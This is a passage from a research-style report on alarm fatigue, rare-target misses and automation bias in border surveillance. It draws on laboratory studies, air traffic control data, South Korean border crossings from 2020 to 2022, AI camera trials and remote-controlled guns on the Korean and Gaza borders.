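| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 2.04 | 1.91 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 2.61 | 0.88 s |

The detection score (d′) measures how well a person distinguishes failures from normal readings, regardless of how readily they report a failure. Guessing gives a score of zero. Students whose aid gave false alarms were slower and less accurate than students with no aid. Students whose aid tended to miss failures did not differ reliably from the unaided group.

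Misses did not reduce compliance, as Meyer's distinction predicts. When the miss-prone aid announced a failure, students responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as with the perfect aid. The group with false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm. They still reported 93% of the announced failures, so they hadn't stopped listening, and Dixon and colleagues infer that they were double-checking the gauge first. The checking was far from perfect, because they also accepted 35% of the false alarms.

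Less expectedly, students whose aid gave false alarms did not seem to rely on its silence. This aid never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. Yet their joystick error in the seconds before any alarm or failure averaged 243, compared with 98 for the group with a perfect aid and 131 for the group with none, evidently because they were still watching the gauge. An earlier drone simulation, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues' *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked participants' eyes and, according to Dixon and colleagues, found that frequent false alarms drew their gaze to the gauges and away from their other tasks.

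Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations. A sudden voice is distracting in itself. A false alarm is also easier to notice than a miss, so people may conclude that the aid is bad in general. Or they may keep glancing at the gauge to be ready for the next alarm. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

The experiment also doesn't fully settle whether false alarms are worse than misses. Joystick error was higher with false alarms (243) than with misses (182), but with about eight students in each group the difference was not statistically significant. The claim that false alarms do more harm therefore depends on the results of the gauge task. One group also heard 72 alarms, while the other heard 8.

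Conditions at a border are better than those in the experiment in one respect and worse in two. False alarms sounded on 80% of the normal trials, a far higher rate than any usable classifier would produce. But because half of all trials contained a failure, 56% of the alarms were real, compared with about 8% of the explained sensor alerts on the southwest border in 2005. The screen also flashed green or red after every trial to tell students whether they had been right, whereas a Border Patrol agent who dismisses an alert seldom finds out whether that was correct.

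### Answering alarms as often as they are true

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured how many alarms people answer when some are false. About 90% of their subjects matched their response rate to the expected share of true alarms, which is known as probability matching. The other 10% or so followed an all-or-none strategy.

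When most alarms are true and nothing distinguishes them from the false ones, people who match their response rate to the share of true alarms make more wrong choices than people who answer every alarm. If 75% of alarms are true, someone who answers all of them makes the right choice 75% of the time, while someone who answers a random 75% is right 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

At a border the loss could be much larger. With a precision of 4.5%, an operator who matched their response rate to the precision would open 9 or 10 of the 209 daily alerts. If they chose those alerts at random, they would find one intruder every two or three days, although nearly ten a day set off an alert.

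That extrapolation is probably too pessimistic. Operators know which sensors tend to fire when cattle pass, so their choices aren't random, and they may have orders to respond. The Border Patrol's records from 2005 don't fit strict matching. Agents established a cause for 38% of the southwest alerts, mostly by investigating. Alarm fatigue may have reduced their effort, but they answered far more than the 8% or so that matching would predict.

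In a 2007 synthesis of earlier experiments, Wickens and Dixon estimated that when an aid's reliability falls below about 70%, people tend to do no better with it than without it. The students' results at 60% are broadly consistent with this.

The figure is a poor minimum standard for a border tower, because reliability here means accuracy. The classifier in the first section's example is 98% accurate, yet more than 95% of its alerts are false. The comparison with unaided work also means little at a border, because forces there can't do without the software.

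### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

Air traffic controllers use software that warns them when two aircraft are on course to come too close. The warnings are often wrong, and investigators have partly attributed some collisions to a cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to alerts after many false ones. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for this effect in radar records of 495 alerts from en-route control, which handles aircraft between airports. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, with a range of 28% to 58%.

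Controllers at the centres with the most false alerts answered true alerts no less often and no later than controllers elsewhere, which suggests that false alerts had not led them to neglect true ones. Those centres had more unanswered alerts, but nothing indicated that these were true alerts. The companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), which covers five facilities and nearly the same number of alerts, also reports no association between higher false-alert rates and more losses of separation. Controllers had often redirected an aircraft before the alert came.

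This anticipation is probably the most important difference between air traffic control and border surveillance. Controllers follow the aircraft as their main job, so an alert usually concerns two planes they already know about, and they can judge it with a glance at the radar display. A border agent who receives a tower alert typically knows nothing about the object beforehand, and one who receives a ground-sensor alert may not even have a picture.

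The controllers' results suggest that how clearly people can see a problem affects how they respond to alarms. When the paths of two aircraft were hard to visualise, controllers relied more on the absence of an alert and complied less with the alerts they received. A fence monitor is in a similar position when an image is too blurred to judge.

The controllers' alerts were also much more reliable than most border alerts, with 42% true even at the worst rate. The study therefore can't show what controllers would do if 95% of their alerts were false. Border operators also have less incentive to check, because ignoring a true conflict alert can lead to a collision within minutes, while an operator who ignores an intruder may never hear of them again.

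*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), which examines conflict alerts over West Africa, warns that controllers may start to disregard all alarms if false conflict alerts are frequent and sound the same as other alarms. The same could happen in a control room that uses one tone for both a low-battery warning and a possible intruder.

The 2009 result also has statistical limits. About 270 true alerts were divided among five facilities, or roughly 54 each. That is enough to reveal widespread neglect but may be too few to show a small decline. The facilities may also have differed in traffic or staffing. Still, these were professionals doing their ordinary work, and their behaviour is good evidence that a high rate of false alerts doesn't always lead to neglect.

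### Rare targets

An operator who opens every image may still miss a person in one of them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, gave 12 observers an artificial baggage-screening task. The targets themselves did not change, but observers missed about four times as large a share of them when they appeared in 1% of the images as when they appeared in half.

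Researchers explain this rare-target effect with two decisions a searcher makes: how much evidence to demand before calling something a target, and how long to search before giving up. When nearly every image is empty, people tend to demand more evidence and give up sooner. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* points out that pressing "nothing there" can also become a reflex, so that the searcher answers before looking properly.

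*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between a condition in which 1 to 30% of trials contained a target and one in which roughly half did. When targets were rare, people's decision thresholds rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large effect for psychology. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change reliably. Rarity therefore moves people along the same ROC curve (see the first section), towards fewer false alarms and more misses.

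The true average is probably smaller than 1.8. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues could also get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons.

Training doesn't seem to remove the effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* that newly trained screeners also miss rare targets, and the combined data show no reliable difference between novices and professionals.

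Most of the low-prevalence experiments used targets in 2 to 5% of trials. If precision is 4.5%, the share of alerted images that contain an intruder is within that range, whereas an agent who watches unfiltered camera pictures may see an intruder in far fewer than 1% of them. A classifier that discards most of the empty scenes therefore makes the agent less prone to this kind of miss in the images that remain.

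Caruso and colleagues found a much larger shift toward saying no in experiments where participants learned after every trial whether they were right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, which reinforces the habit. Without feedback, some experiments found no shift, and in certain tasks where people classify one item at a time, they began to accept more doubtful items as targets. Checking an alerted image resembles those tasks at least as much as it resembles searching a suitcase, so an operator who never learns the outcome might become too ready to see a person in a blurred shape.

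People also tend to miss a particular type of target more often when that type is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-search game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Results from a game may not apply to real surveillance, and the rarest items may have been harder to see for other reasons. But a border operator who sees walkers every night and a raft under a tarpaulin once a year could well be prone to missing the raft.

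### Trusting the machine too much

Alarm fatigue makes people doubt a machine, while automation bias leads them to accept its output, including the absence of an alarm, without checking other evidence. The same operator can show both. After weeks of false alarms, an agent may dismiss alerts without investigating them and still assume that the desert is empty when there are no alerts.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied who is most likely to defer to a machine by giving about 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national-security setting, with advice from a decision aid. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those with a little more knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. The difficulty of the task, people's self-confidence and how the aid was described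 also affected their answers.

If the pattern holds for border forces, a brief introduction to the software could leave recruits more trusting than no introduction. But the experiment compared people who already differed in their knowledge, so it doesn't show what a training course would do. The participants were also members of the public who wouldn't be held responsible for a missed intruder and hadn't spent months using one system.

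Dixon and colleagues' experiment with students shows that a specific warning can help. The students had been told that their aid would miss failures, and they saw examples throughout the session. When the aid missed a failure, they overlooked it only 5% of the time, but they also reported a failure on 18% of the normal trials. Border agents get neither the warning nor the examples unless the force measures its misses and passes on the results.

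### Remedies

#### A second sensor

In Cazares's cargo example, adding a second scanner raised precision from 15% to 81%, while the number of bombs detected fell from 90 to 88. If operators responded to a random share of alarms equal to the system's precision, they would act on about 14 of the 90 bombs detected without the second scanner and about 72 of the 88 detected with it. Real operators don't follow such a simple rule, as the controllers show, but the calculation shows how a system with a slightly lower hit rate can stop more threats.

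#### Graded alerts

A graded system replaces the single alarm with levels such as "possible" and "probable". An operator could then answer strong alerts at once and weak ones when time allows. There is little evidence for this. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, which covers cockpit traffic displays, calls for more research on alerts that express likelihood. Graded alerts also depend on confidence scores that match how often the system is correct. The experimental missile classifier that was about 90% confident but only 25% correct would have labelled its errors "probable".

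#### Showing the image

The towers on the US–Mexico border already show agents the picture behind an alert. The controllers' results support this practice, since they could check an alert against the radar display. But the students with the hard-to-read gauge could also check, and they still accepted a third of the false alarms and lost time. The benefit of showing the evidence therefore depends on how quickly a person can judge it.

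Pointing to the suspicious object does not eliminate the rare-target effect either. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier experiments. In one, people had to pick the item that looked most like the target, even if no target was present, and the effect disappeared. In the other, people picked an item and then had to say whether it really was a target. The effect returned when they answered that question, which is the one a border agent answers when the software draws a box around a shape.

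#### More staff and second readers

More staff would help where alerts go unanswered for lack of time. The students' joystick errors also suggest that false alarms do more harm when operators have a second task, as the Border Patrol's dispatchers did in 2005. But that experiment did not vary the workload, so it doesn't show how many screens or alerts one person can handle.

Becker and colleagues report that having two people examine the same image reduced the rare-target effect in one study but not in another. It also doubles the labour, and a force that already leaves alerts unanswered is unlikely to have enough staff to do this for every image. Having the second person examine only the images that the first found doubtful would take less work, but it would miss intruders whom the first confidently dismissed.

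#### Inserted test targets

Airports in many countries already insert fictitious threats into X-ray images of real bags. When the screener spots one, the software reveals that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training.

Becker and colleagues tested whether such targets also help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. In the control block, 10% of the 250 trials contained a T. In the other block, the experimenters added 50 test trials with feedback, either in one batch or spread through the session. Both versions improved detection of the real targets. Students also took longer to declare an image empty, about 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

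Older evidence is less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven attempts to improve rare-target search in simulated screening. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, but they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports an experiment in which inserted cases did not improve detection compared with having two people read each image.

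Becker and colleagues' later experiments suggest that test targets work mainly by making targets seem more common, so a force would need plenty of them. Spreading 50 test targets through the session raised the share of images with a target from 10% to 25%. In the border example, supervisors would have to add about 57 test images to the 209 real alerts each day to reach 25%. Checking these at two minutes each would add nearly two hours to the existing seven.

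The test targets also have to look like the real ones. When students searched for both a T and an O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the test trials contained it. Pictures of upright walkers in clear weather would probably do little to help people detect intruders who are crawling, riding or huddled together. The classifier is also more likely to miss these intruders, and the force may have few pictures of them to insert.

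Even if inserted targets did not improve detection, the force could use them to measure how often its operators recognise an intruder in an alerted image. Staged crossings can test the whole chain, but they are too expensive to run every day. Software can insert a test image into any shift and record the operator's answer.

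## South Korea's border cameras, 2020 to 2022

Armies seldom publish how their soldiers responded to alarms, so it is hard to tell whether false alarms make real border guards less alert, as they do students in a laboratory. South Korea has published some of this information. People crossed its border with North Korea in July 2020, November 2020, February 2021 and January 2022, and each time soldiers failed to stop them there. After at least three of these crossings, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military command, reported how often cameras had recorded the person, whether alarms had sounded and what the soldiers on duty had done.

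### Fence, cameras and screens

The South Korean army guards about 250 km of fence along the southern edge of the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), the strip of land between the two countries, from positions it calls general outposts (GOPs). *An Exploratory Study on the Success Factors of the GOP Scientific Guard* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) describes the three parts of the surveillance system on this line. Cameras look for movement by day and night, sensors on the fence react to cutting or climbing, and a control room receives the alarms and passes them to neighbouring and higher units.

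*Study on Upgrading the Scientific Boundary Monitoring System* (Lee and Son, 2022) says the short-range cameras reach 200 metres around the fence and the medium-range cameras reach 1 km. Soldiers also have thermal cameras, called thermal observation devices, that can find a person inside the DMZ at night. Coastal units watch the shore with their own cameras.

The GOP cameras' software uses video motion detection, which does not identify what moved. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2023) write in *Efficacy analysis for the AI-based Scientific Border Security System based on Radar* that the software is so unreliable that the soldier on duty has to check the picture every time. The soldier therefore has to identify what moved, a task that a classifier performs on American towers.

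The army started the project after two embarrassing crossings in 2004 and 2005. According to Kim and colleagues, evaluators judged both the 2006–07 pilot and the first full version in 2012 unfit for combat, and the army installed the present system only in 2015 and 2016. Yang Nak-gyu's *Forward Area Modernization System Still Defective*, a column in the newspaper Asia Economy, adds that the military had by then relaxed its performance requirements considerably, because commanders counted installation as an achievement. Yang reports 2,749 faults and errors between September 2015 and August 2020, or 1.5 a day. Lee and Son report 1.4 a day for the first year and a half, so the system hardly became more reliable.

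### A false alarm every four and a half minutes

There is one official figure for how often the system raised the false alarms that were said to have numbed the guards. Yang reports that the Joint Chiefs analysed the front-line system from February to June 2020 and found that each company's outpost had a false alarm every 4 minutes 30 seconds on average. A bird landing or a strong wind could cause one.

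That is an average of 320 false alarms a day, which would take one soldier nearly 11 hours to check at two minutes each. No company could send a patrol to 320 places a day, so soldiers must have dismissed nearly all of these alarms from the control room. Some nights would have been much worse than the average, since a gale can set off many alarms in an hour.

The figure doesn't include a count of real alarms, so precision has to be estimated. An outpost with one crossing in five years would also have about 584,000 false alarms. Under the rule in the first section, checking every alarm is justified only if missing that one person does more harm than 584,000 checks, which would take about 19,000 hours of soldiers' time. A government that fears armed infiltrators may well decide that the checks are worthwhile, but a conscript could serve his whole term without seeing a real alarm.

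The figure should be treated with caution because the Joint Chiefs made the analysis to justify buying a successor, which gave them an interest in a high number. Yang does not separate fence alarms from camera alarms. The figure also covers the land front, whereas the best-documented missed alarms of the period came from cameras on the coast.

### The landing at Goseong

On the night of 15 February 2021, a North Korean man in a diving suit swam south along the east coast. He came ashore in Goseong county, which the 22nd Infantry Division guards. The times below come from the Joint Chiefs' inquiry, as reported in The Korea Times' *North Korean man caught on CCTV cameras 10 times* (2021), Daum News' *Cameras caught visitor from North, soldiers took longer* and Yang's *Swimmer's Defection Spotted 10 Times but Missed 8 Times*.

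| Time | What happened | Military response |
|---|---|---|
| About 7 p.m. | The man enters the sea in the North | None |
| 1:05 a.m. | He comes ashore near an observatory | None |
| 1:05–1:38 | Four coastal cameras record him five times | Two alarms sound; nobody acts |
| 1:40–1:50 | He passes through a drain under the coastal fence | None; the division did not know of the drain |
| 4:12–4:14 | Fence cameras record him three times | No alarm sounds; nobody notices |
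| 4:16–4:18 | Cameras at a checkpoint record him twice | A soldier recognises an intruder |
| 4:47 | A rapid-alert system informs key departments | The division commander hears three minutes later |
| 7:27 | Soldiers find the man | They take him into custody |

Soldiers overlooked eight of the ten recordings. The alarms did better than that number suggests, because a guard force needs only one alarm per intruder. The coastal cameras raised alarms on two of five recordings, both within 33 minutes of the landing, while the man was still on the seaward side of the fence, but nobody acted on either alarm.

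KTTZ's *North Korea Defector Swims To South, Evading Border Guards For 6 Hours*, an NPR report, gives the fullest explanation of the two alarms, citing an unnamed Joint Chiefs official quoted by the Yonhap news agency. A soldier who was adjusting the computerised surveillance system when one alarm sounded took it for an error and ignored it. A work phone call distracted another soldier from the second alarm.

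Other accounts leave out this difference. Yang writes that the soldiers in the control room did not notice the alarms, and Daum News reports that they were busy with other tasks. The difference matters because dismissing an alarm involves a judgement about how far to trust the system, which a soldier on the telephone may not have made. The evidence for the difference is one official's remark, which NPR received second-hand. Ditzler and Chang (2021) report in *South Korean military report faults border guards for overlooking North Korean defector* that the Joint Chiefs declined to give the newspaper Stars and Stripes a transcript of the briefing.

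In a separate failure, the fence cameras raised no alarm at 4:12, although they recorded the man three times in about two minutes. The sensor worked, but either the software missed the movement or the cameras had no working alarm function. The press reports do not explain which, and they disagree about who ran these cameras. Daum News names the navy, Yang names a joint operations support centre, and Kyunghyang Shinmun's *A North Korean Defector Was Caught on Surveillance Cameras 10 Times* mentions only "a military unit". If another service ran them, the man got past two different groups of watchers.

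A soldier recognised the intruder 3 hours 11 minutes after the landing, and the capture took another 3 hours 11 minutes. About half an hour of this second period passed before the alert reached key departments. Better cameras on the beach would not have shortened this period, and the Joint Chiefs found that soldiers had not followed the manual for such situations.

Yang's *Swimming Defection... Questions Piling Up One After Another* compares the official account of a six-hour swim with military survival tables, which allow only about two hours in water that cold, even with a waterproof suit. The Joint Chiefs replied that thick clothing and a southward current had helped the defector, though the national hydrographic agency's website showed the current flowing north. These discrepancies cast doubt on where and when he entered the water, but not on the recordings made after he left it.

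### Three other crossings

#### July 2020: a swimmer taken for driftwood

A 24-year-old man who had defected to South Korea returned to the North in the early hours of 18 July 2020. He took a taxi to the shore of Ganghwa Island, on the western border, and entered the water through a drain. Cameras recorded him seven times, but the sentries mistook him for a log or other floating debris, according to Yang's *Captured 7 Times on Military Surveillance Equipment at the Time of Defection*.

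The official account does not establish that anyone studied all seven pictures and misjudged each one. The sentries may have looked at only some of them. A recognition error would still be easy to understand, because a swimmer shows little more than a head above the water and a sentry who has watched a river for months has seen a lot of driftwood. Based on the rare-target experiments, even an attentive observer would be expected to make the same mistake.

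Investigators also found that 64 files were missing from a thermal observation device. The Joint Chiefs said that someone had deleted them unintentionally while reorganising the storage, and that nobody could recover them. DW's *North Korean 'defector' triggers border security concerns* (2020) reports that South Korea confirmed the crossing only after North Korean state media had announced it. Without that announcement, the military might never have counted this miss.

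#### November 2020: a silent fence

In November 2020 a North Korean climbed three barbed-wire fences near the eastern end of the DMZ, and no alarm sounded. South Korean media, cited by DW, reported that the fence sensors had malfunctioned. If so, this was a sensor miss, the simplest of the failures here, because operators had no alarm to respond to. But the press reports are weak evidence for the cause, since a working sensor could also have failed to detect a careful climber.

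KTTZ says the man went undetected for 14 hours, but DW's account partly contradicts this. DW reports that surveillance equipment spotted him at 7:26 p.m., and that troops raised the alert level, began a search and confronted him at 9:50 the next morning. By this account, the soldiers knew within minutes that somebody was there, but without an alarm from the fence they had less information about where he had crossed.

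#### January 2022: an answered alarm

On New Year's Day 2022, a man crossed the fence from south to north. The military believed he was the same person who had climbed over it in November 2020, according to Daum News' *N. Korean man redefected unnoticed although military cameras spotted him 5 times*. A camera had picked him up at 12:51 p.m. near the Civilian Control Line, which marks the restricted area behind the border, but soldiers only broadcast a warning. At 6:36 p.m. he climbed the fence, and this time an alarm sounded.

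According to Yang's *This Man Was Able to Defect to North Korea Due to Misjudgments*, six soldiers, including the platoon leader, went to the place, checked the fence for damage and reported nothing abnormal. Daum News writes of six "units", which seems a large force for one stretch of fence. Yang puts the crossing at 12:51 p.m., but the evening time is more plausible, because Daum News gives separate events for the two times and thermal equipment did not find the man in the DMZ until 9:17 p.m.

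The soldiers looked for a cut in the fence, but a man who climbs over may leave no trace. The footage could still have shown them the intrusion, since three cameras had recorded him five times. The soldiers watching live had missed him, partly because the picture was blurred and a guard post stood in the way. When the unit replayed the footage, it looked at the wrong minutes. The storage server's clock was about four minutes off because nobody had carried out the twice-daily synchronisation. Climbing a fence takes far less than four minutes, so a viewer who watched only the minute or two around the recorded alarm time would have seen an empty fence. Watching ten minutes on either side would have included him.

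The head of the battalion's control room then closed the matter without telling the battalion commander. When the thermal device detected the man at 9:17 p.m., the commander assumed he was a defector on his way south. NK News' *ROK military initially thought border crosser was fleeing to South Korea* reports that this mistake delayed the attempt to stop him. He was in North Korea by 10:49 p.m., 92 minutes after the detection.

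#### Five failures in four crossings

| Crossing | What the equipment did | What failed first |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Recorded the man seven times | Recognition: sentries saw driftwood |
| November 2020 | Fence alarm stayed silent | Sensor, according to press reports |
| February 2021, beach | Recorded him five times, raised two alarms | Response: one alarm dismissed, one missed |
| February 2021, fence cameras | Recorded him three times, raised no alarm | Motion software or its settings, then the watchers |
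| January 2022 | Fence alarm sounded; cameras recorded him five times | Verification: wrong evidence, wrong minutes |

Alarm fatigue could explain the dismissed alarm of February 2021, but not the fence's failure to sound an alarm in November 2020. It is also a poor explanation for January 2022, because a platoon leader and five others went out to look. At most, long experience of harmless alarms made them more willing to believe that this one was harmless too.

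These four crossings are all failures. Daniel Pinkston, a professor of international relations in Seoul, told DW that the military detects and deals with many other attempts. The four cases are therefore not enough to calculate a miss rate, and the same is true of the bodies near American towers.

### Negligence, workload and design

The Joint Chiefs blamed the soldiers at Goseong, saying in a release quoted by The Korea Times that those on guard duty "failed to abide by due procedures". Considerable evidence supports this. Two alarms sounded and nobody investigated either. The Joint Chiefs' inspectors found three drains missing from the 22nd Division's list. After the Ganghwa crossing, the authorities had ordered border units to check the barriers in all drains by August 2020, and Daum News reports that the division had not done so. A source at the Joint Chiefs said the drains were hard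 to see and that there might be landmines nearby. A former soldier who knew the area replied that it had no undiscovered mines and called the explanation an admission of negligence.

The division also had an unusually large area to guard, with 30 km of land border and 70 km of coast. Other front-line divisions covered 25 to 40 km of land border. Kyunghyang Shinmun describes the division's area as twice the usual size and says it had three brigades and no reserve brigade. Length is a crude measure of work, since a quiet beach needs fewer soldiers per kilometre than the DMZ, but this was the only division that had to guard both a land border and a coast.

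The design of the control room may also have contributed. The soldier who ignored the first alarm was adjusting the system at the time. If the adjustment changed the picture, software that compares frames could have treated the change as movement, so "error" was a plausible guess. Wind, a known cause of false alarms on the land front, was blowing at 10 to 13 metres a second that night. It would have been safer to have a second soldier check every alarm during an adjustment, and to keep each alarm on the screen until somebody recorded its cause, so that a telephone call could only delay the check.

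Negligence and overload are compatible explanations, since overworked people often cope by skipping procedures. The alarm log from that control room would help to distinguish them. If soldiers there normally checked nearly every alarm, the two failures look like individual lapses, but if they normally dismissed most alarms, the two soldiers were following common practice and were unlucky that a man was on the beach. Neither the Joint Chiefs' published findings nor the press reports give the share of alarms that soldiers checked. But defence ministry inspectors who visited the division in March 2021 found frequent false alarms, which they attributed to ageing equipment (Yang, 2021).

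The military's remedies suggest that it did not fully believe its own explanation. It promised stricter discipline, and reporters pointed out that it had done the same after the two crossings of 2020. But in April 2021 the defence ministry also took measures that address workload. It postponed closing the corps headquarters above the division by about a year and a half, added a battalion for coastal surveillance and planned to expand the reserve battalion from about 40 soldiers to about 500. At the same time, it went ahead with disbanding a neighbouring division, which would further enlarge the 22nd Division's area.

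The ministry also wanted to hand the coast over to the Coast Guard. In a 2014 trial in one western district, the army had used about 8,600 people for coastal surveillance and the Coast Guard had about 50, according to Yang's *Three Upcoming Issues in Coastal Surveillance*.

### Radar and AI cameras

The same ministry review approved AI-based surveillance for the 22nd Division in April 2021. The pilot was to start that year where the crossings had happened and expand to the whole division in 2022. The ministry expected the software to reduce false alarms sharply by learning from data. In Yang's column on the defective front-line system, a military official said that no local officer understood what the equipment was or how it worked.

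Plans for the rest of the front grew. Yang had reported a budget of 270 billion won for a successor system from 2025. By 2023, Kim and colleagues were reporting a budget of about 480 billion won for 2023 to 2026, covering new cameras, new fence sensors and AI image analysis. In January 2024, the defence procurement agency announced a system that combined thermal and short-wave infrared cameras with software that distinguishes people from wildlife, according to Daum News' *South Korean military to integrate AI in frontline surveillance*.

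Distinguishing people from wildlife is more useful here than in Arizona because few civilians walk along the DMZ fence, so a person who is not on a scheduled patrol is nearly always of interest. Software that rejects birds, deer and moving grass therefore removes most of the false alarms. If it rejected 99% of the 320 daily false alarms, about three would remain, few enough for soldiers to visit every one. This filtering is useful only if the software does not also reject people.

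Lee and colleagues, most of whom teach at the Korea Military Academy, describe the most informative published trial. In it, a front-line division has been testing a radar-based system since the procurement agency bought it in 2021. The radar tracks moving objects out to 500 metres, aims two cameras at them and sets the zoom. A YOLO network, from the same family as the detectors discussed earlier, then finds and labels objects in the visible and thermal images.

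In clear weather, the system detected and identified more than 90% of people who ran, walked, stooped or squatted, and 86.3% of those who crawled by day. The figures come from a presentation by the company Novacos, which also helped pay for the paper.

The academy team tested the system in artificial rain and fog and in one natural fog. A man in combat dress made up to 21 passes at each distance, using the same five ways of moving. The radar detected him every time. The visible-light camera never detected him in the reported conditions, and the thermal camera's success depended on the distance and on whether the radar was on. In the natural fog, the thermal camera detected him at 100 metres on every pass with the radar on, but on 25% of passes with it off.

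This is good evidence that radar cueing helps, because the camera, the man and the fog were the same with and without it. Even so, 21 successes in 21 passes show only that the hit rate was at least 87%, with 95% confidence. The test also did not measure whether the software could tell a person from an animal. The team had not trained the software at that site, so it counted a pass as a success if the camera marked the man as either one. In a real crossing, an animal label might have produced no alert.

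The team also did not test empty scenes for false alarms, although it concluded that adding radar would reduce them. The radar may well help, but it also detects deer in weather that would hide them from a camera, which could cause additional false alarms.

Lee and Son report a higher score from a much easier test. They trained a network on pictures of cars, helicopters, tanks and people from the internet, and it classified 39 of 40 test images correctly. None of the pictures came from a border camera. They present the result as a sign that the approach is feasible, and it supports no more than that. Oh and Ma (2024), in *A Study on Object Detection in Low-Light Defense Environment*, write that detection gets worse in low light, especially when faint light distorts objects and adds noise, as it can at the front.

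All these results come from pilots and laboratories, so they do not show how well the system announced in 2024 works on the fence. Hallam (2026) reports in *North Korean soldier crosses border to South* that in June 2026 the military detained a North Korean soldier who had crossed the border. His detention is little evidence of the system's performance, because a camera, a fence sensor or a sentry could have noticed him first. Even if an AI camera did, a system that catches 95% of crossers is only about twice as likely to detect any one of them as a system that catches half.

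## Remote-controlled guns and the Gaza barrier on 7 October 2023

In the cases so far, an alert led at most to a camera check or a patrol, but Israel and South Korea have also connected border sensors to machine guns. A remote weapon station is a gun and camera on a motorised mount, aimed and fired by a soldier at a screen elsewhere. Israel had such stations along the Gaza fence on 7 October 2023, when Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that ruled Gaza, led an attack that killed around 1,200 people. The inquiries that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) published in 2025 only partly support the common explanation that the technology failed, because the people watching the screens saw the attackers before they got through the fence.

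### From a cue to a shot

The arms maker Rafael sells Israel's remote-controlled gun stations as Sentry Tech, and soldiers call them See-Shoot. According to Defense Update's *Lethal Presence*, Rafael tested a prototype in 2004 and then installed the stations along the Gaza line. Each station has a 7.62 mm or half-inch machine gun under a bulletproof cover, usually on a concrete tower.

A ground sensor, camera or aircraft detects something near the fence, and the gun and its camera turn to that position. An observer studies the picture and judges who the person is and what they are doing. If the target is valid and the situation meets the rules of engagement (the orders on when soldiers may shoot), a commander can approve the shot, and the observer then presses a button. Defense Industry Daily's *Israel Deploying "See-Shoot" RWS Along Gaza* says the stations required a human to activate and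 fire the gun "for now".

Defense Update doesn't mention any software that classifies targets, so the observers apparently do this themselves. Most are young women who watch the border from operations rooms near the fence. Before the stations arrived, they had to hand each target over to another unit, and the target had often disappeared by the time that unit was ready. With See-Shoot, the whole process takes place in one room, and one observer can operate several guns. This is faster, but it leaves less time to correct a wrong identification, and an enemy who captures the room stops both the watching and the shooting.

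### Could the South Korean robot fire by itself?

Samsung Techwin developed the SGR-A1 sentry robot for the South Korean government. *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (Kumagai, 2007) describes its low-light camera, built-in machine gun and pattern-recognition software that distinguishes humans from animals and other objects. The software makes the first identification, but whether it could also decide to fire is disputed.

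An essay on the legal site Lawfare collects the main statements. In 2007 Myung Ho Yoo, one of the developers, said that "the ultimate decision about shooting should be made by a human, not the robot". The essay's inference from "should" that the robot was able to decide is weak, because an engineer could say the same of a machine that cannot fire without permission. A report by California Polytechnic State University for the US Office of Naval Research is better evidence, as it describes an autonomous function. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and several news organisations also say the robot has one, though they may all have relied on the same early descriptions.

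Samsung denied that its SGR-A1 robot could fire automatically. The company told Popular Science in 2007 that a person must engage a key before pressing the fire button. In 2010 its spokesperson Huh Kwang-hak said the robots could carry out surveillance automatically but could not fire automatically. Human Rights Watch (2012) also wrote that the SGR-A1 fires if a human gives the command, although it called the robot a precursor to a fully autonomous weapon.

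The essay concludes, in a passage reprinted in Stanford CIS's *The South Korean Sentry*, that nobody outside can be sure. It adds that neither Samsung nor South Korea could admit to an autonomous function, given the bad press about killer robots. A denial is therefore weak evidence, though assuming that it must be hiding something is no better founded. A machine that can find a person, aim and fire on an electrical command may need only a change of software to do all three unaided, so both sides could be partly right, depending on whether "capable" refers to the robot as delivered or to what its owner could make of it. Settling the question would take access to the control software or a witnessed test.

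A human at the fire button can still make the wrong choice, especially if automation bias leads the operator to approve whatever the software marks. Human Rights Watch's picture shows the robot in a test with a surrendering enemy soldier. Software can recognise a human without recognising a surrender, and an intruder may not be an attacker, as with the defector who swam to Goseong in 2021.

### What the observers saw before the attack

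*Women Soldiers in War Rooms on the Gaza Front* (Rotlevy, Harel and Daphna-Tekoah, 2024) is the fullest collection of observers' testimony. Between December 2023 and August 2024, the researchers interviewed soldiers and officers from five bases near Gaza, as well as parents of observers. Knowing that the attack had happened may have sharpened the interviewees' memory of some warnings and blurred their memory of others.

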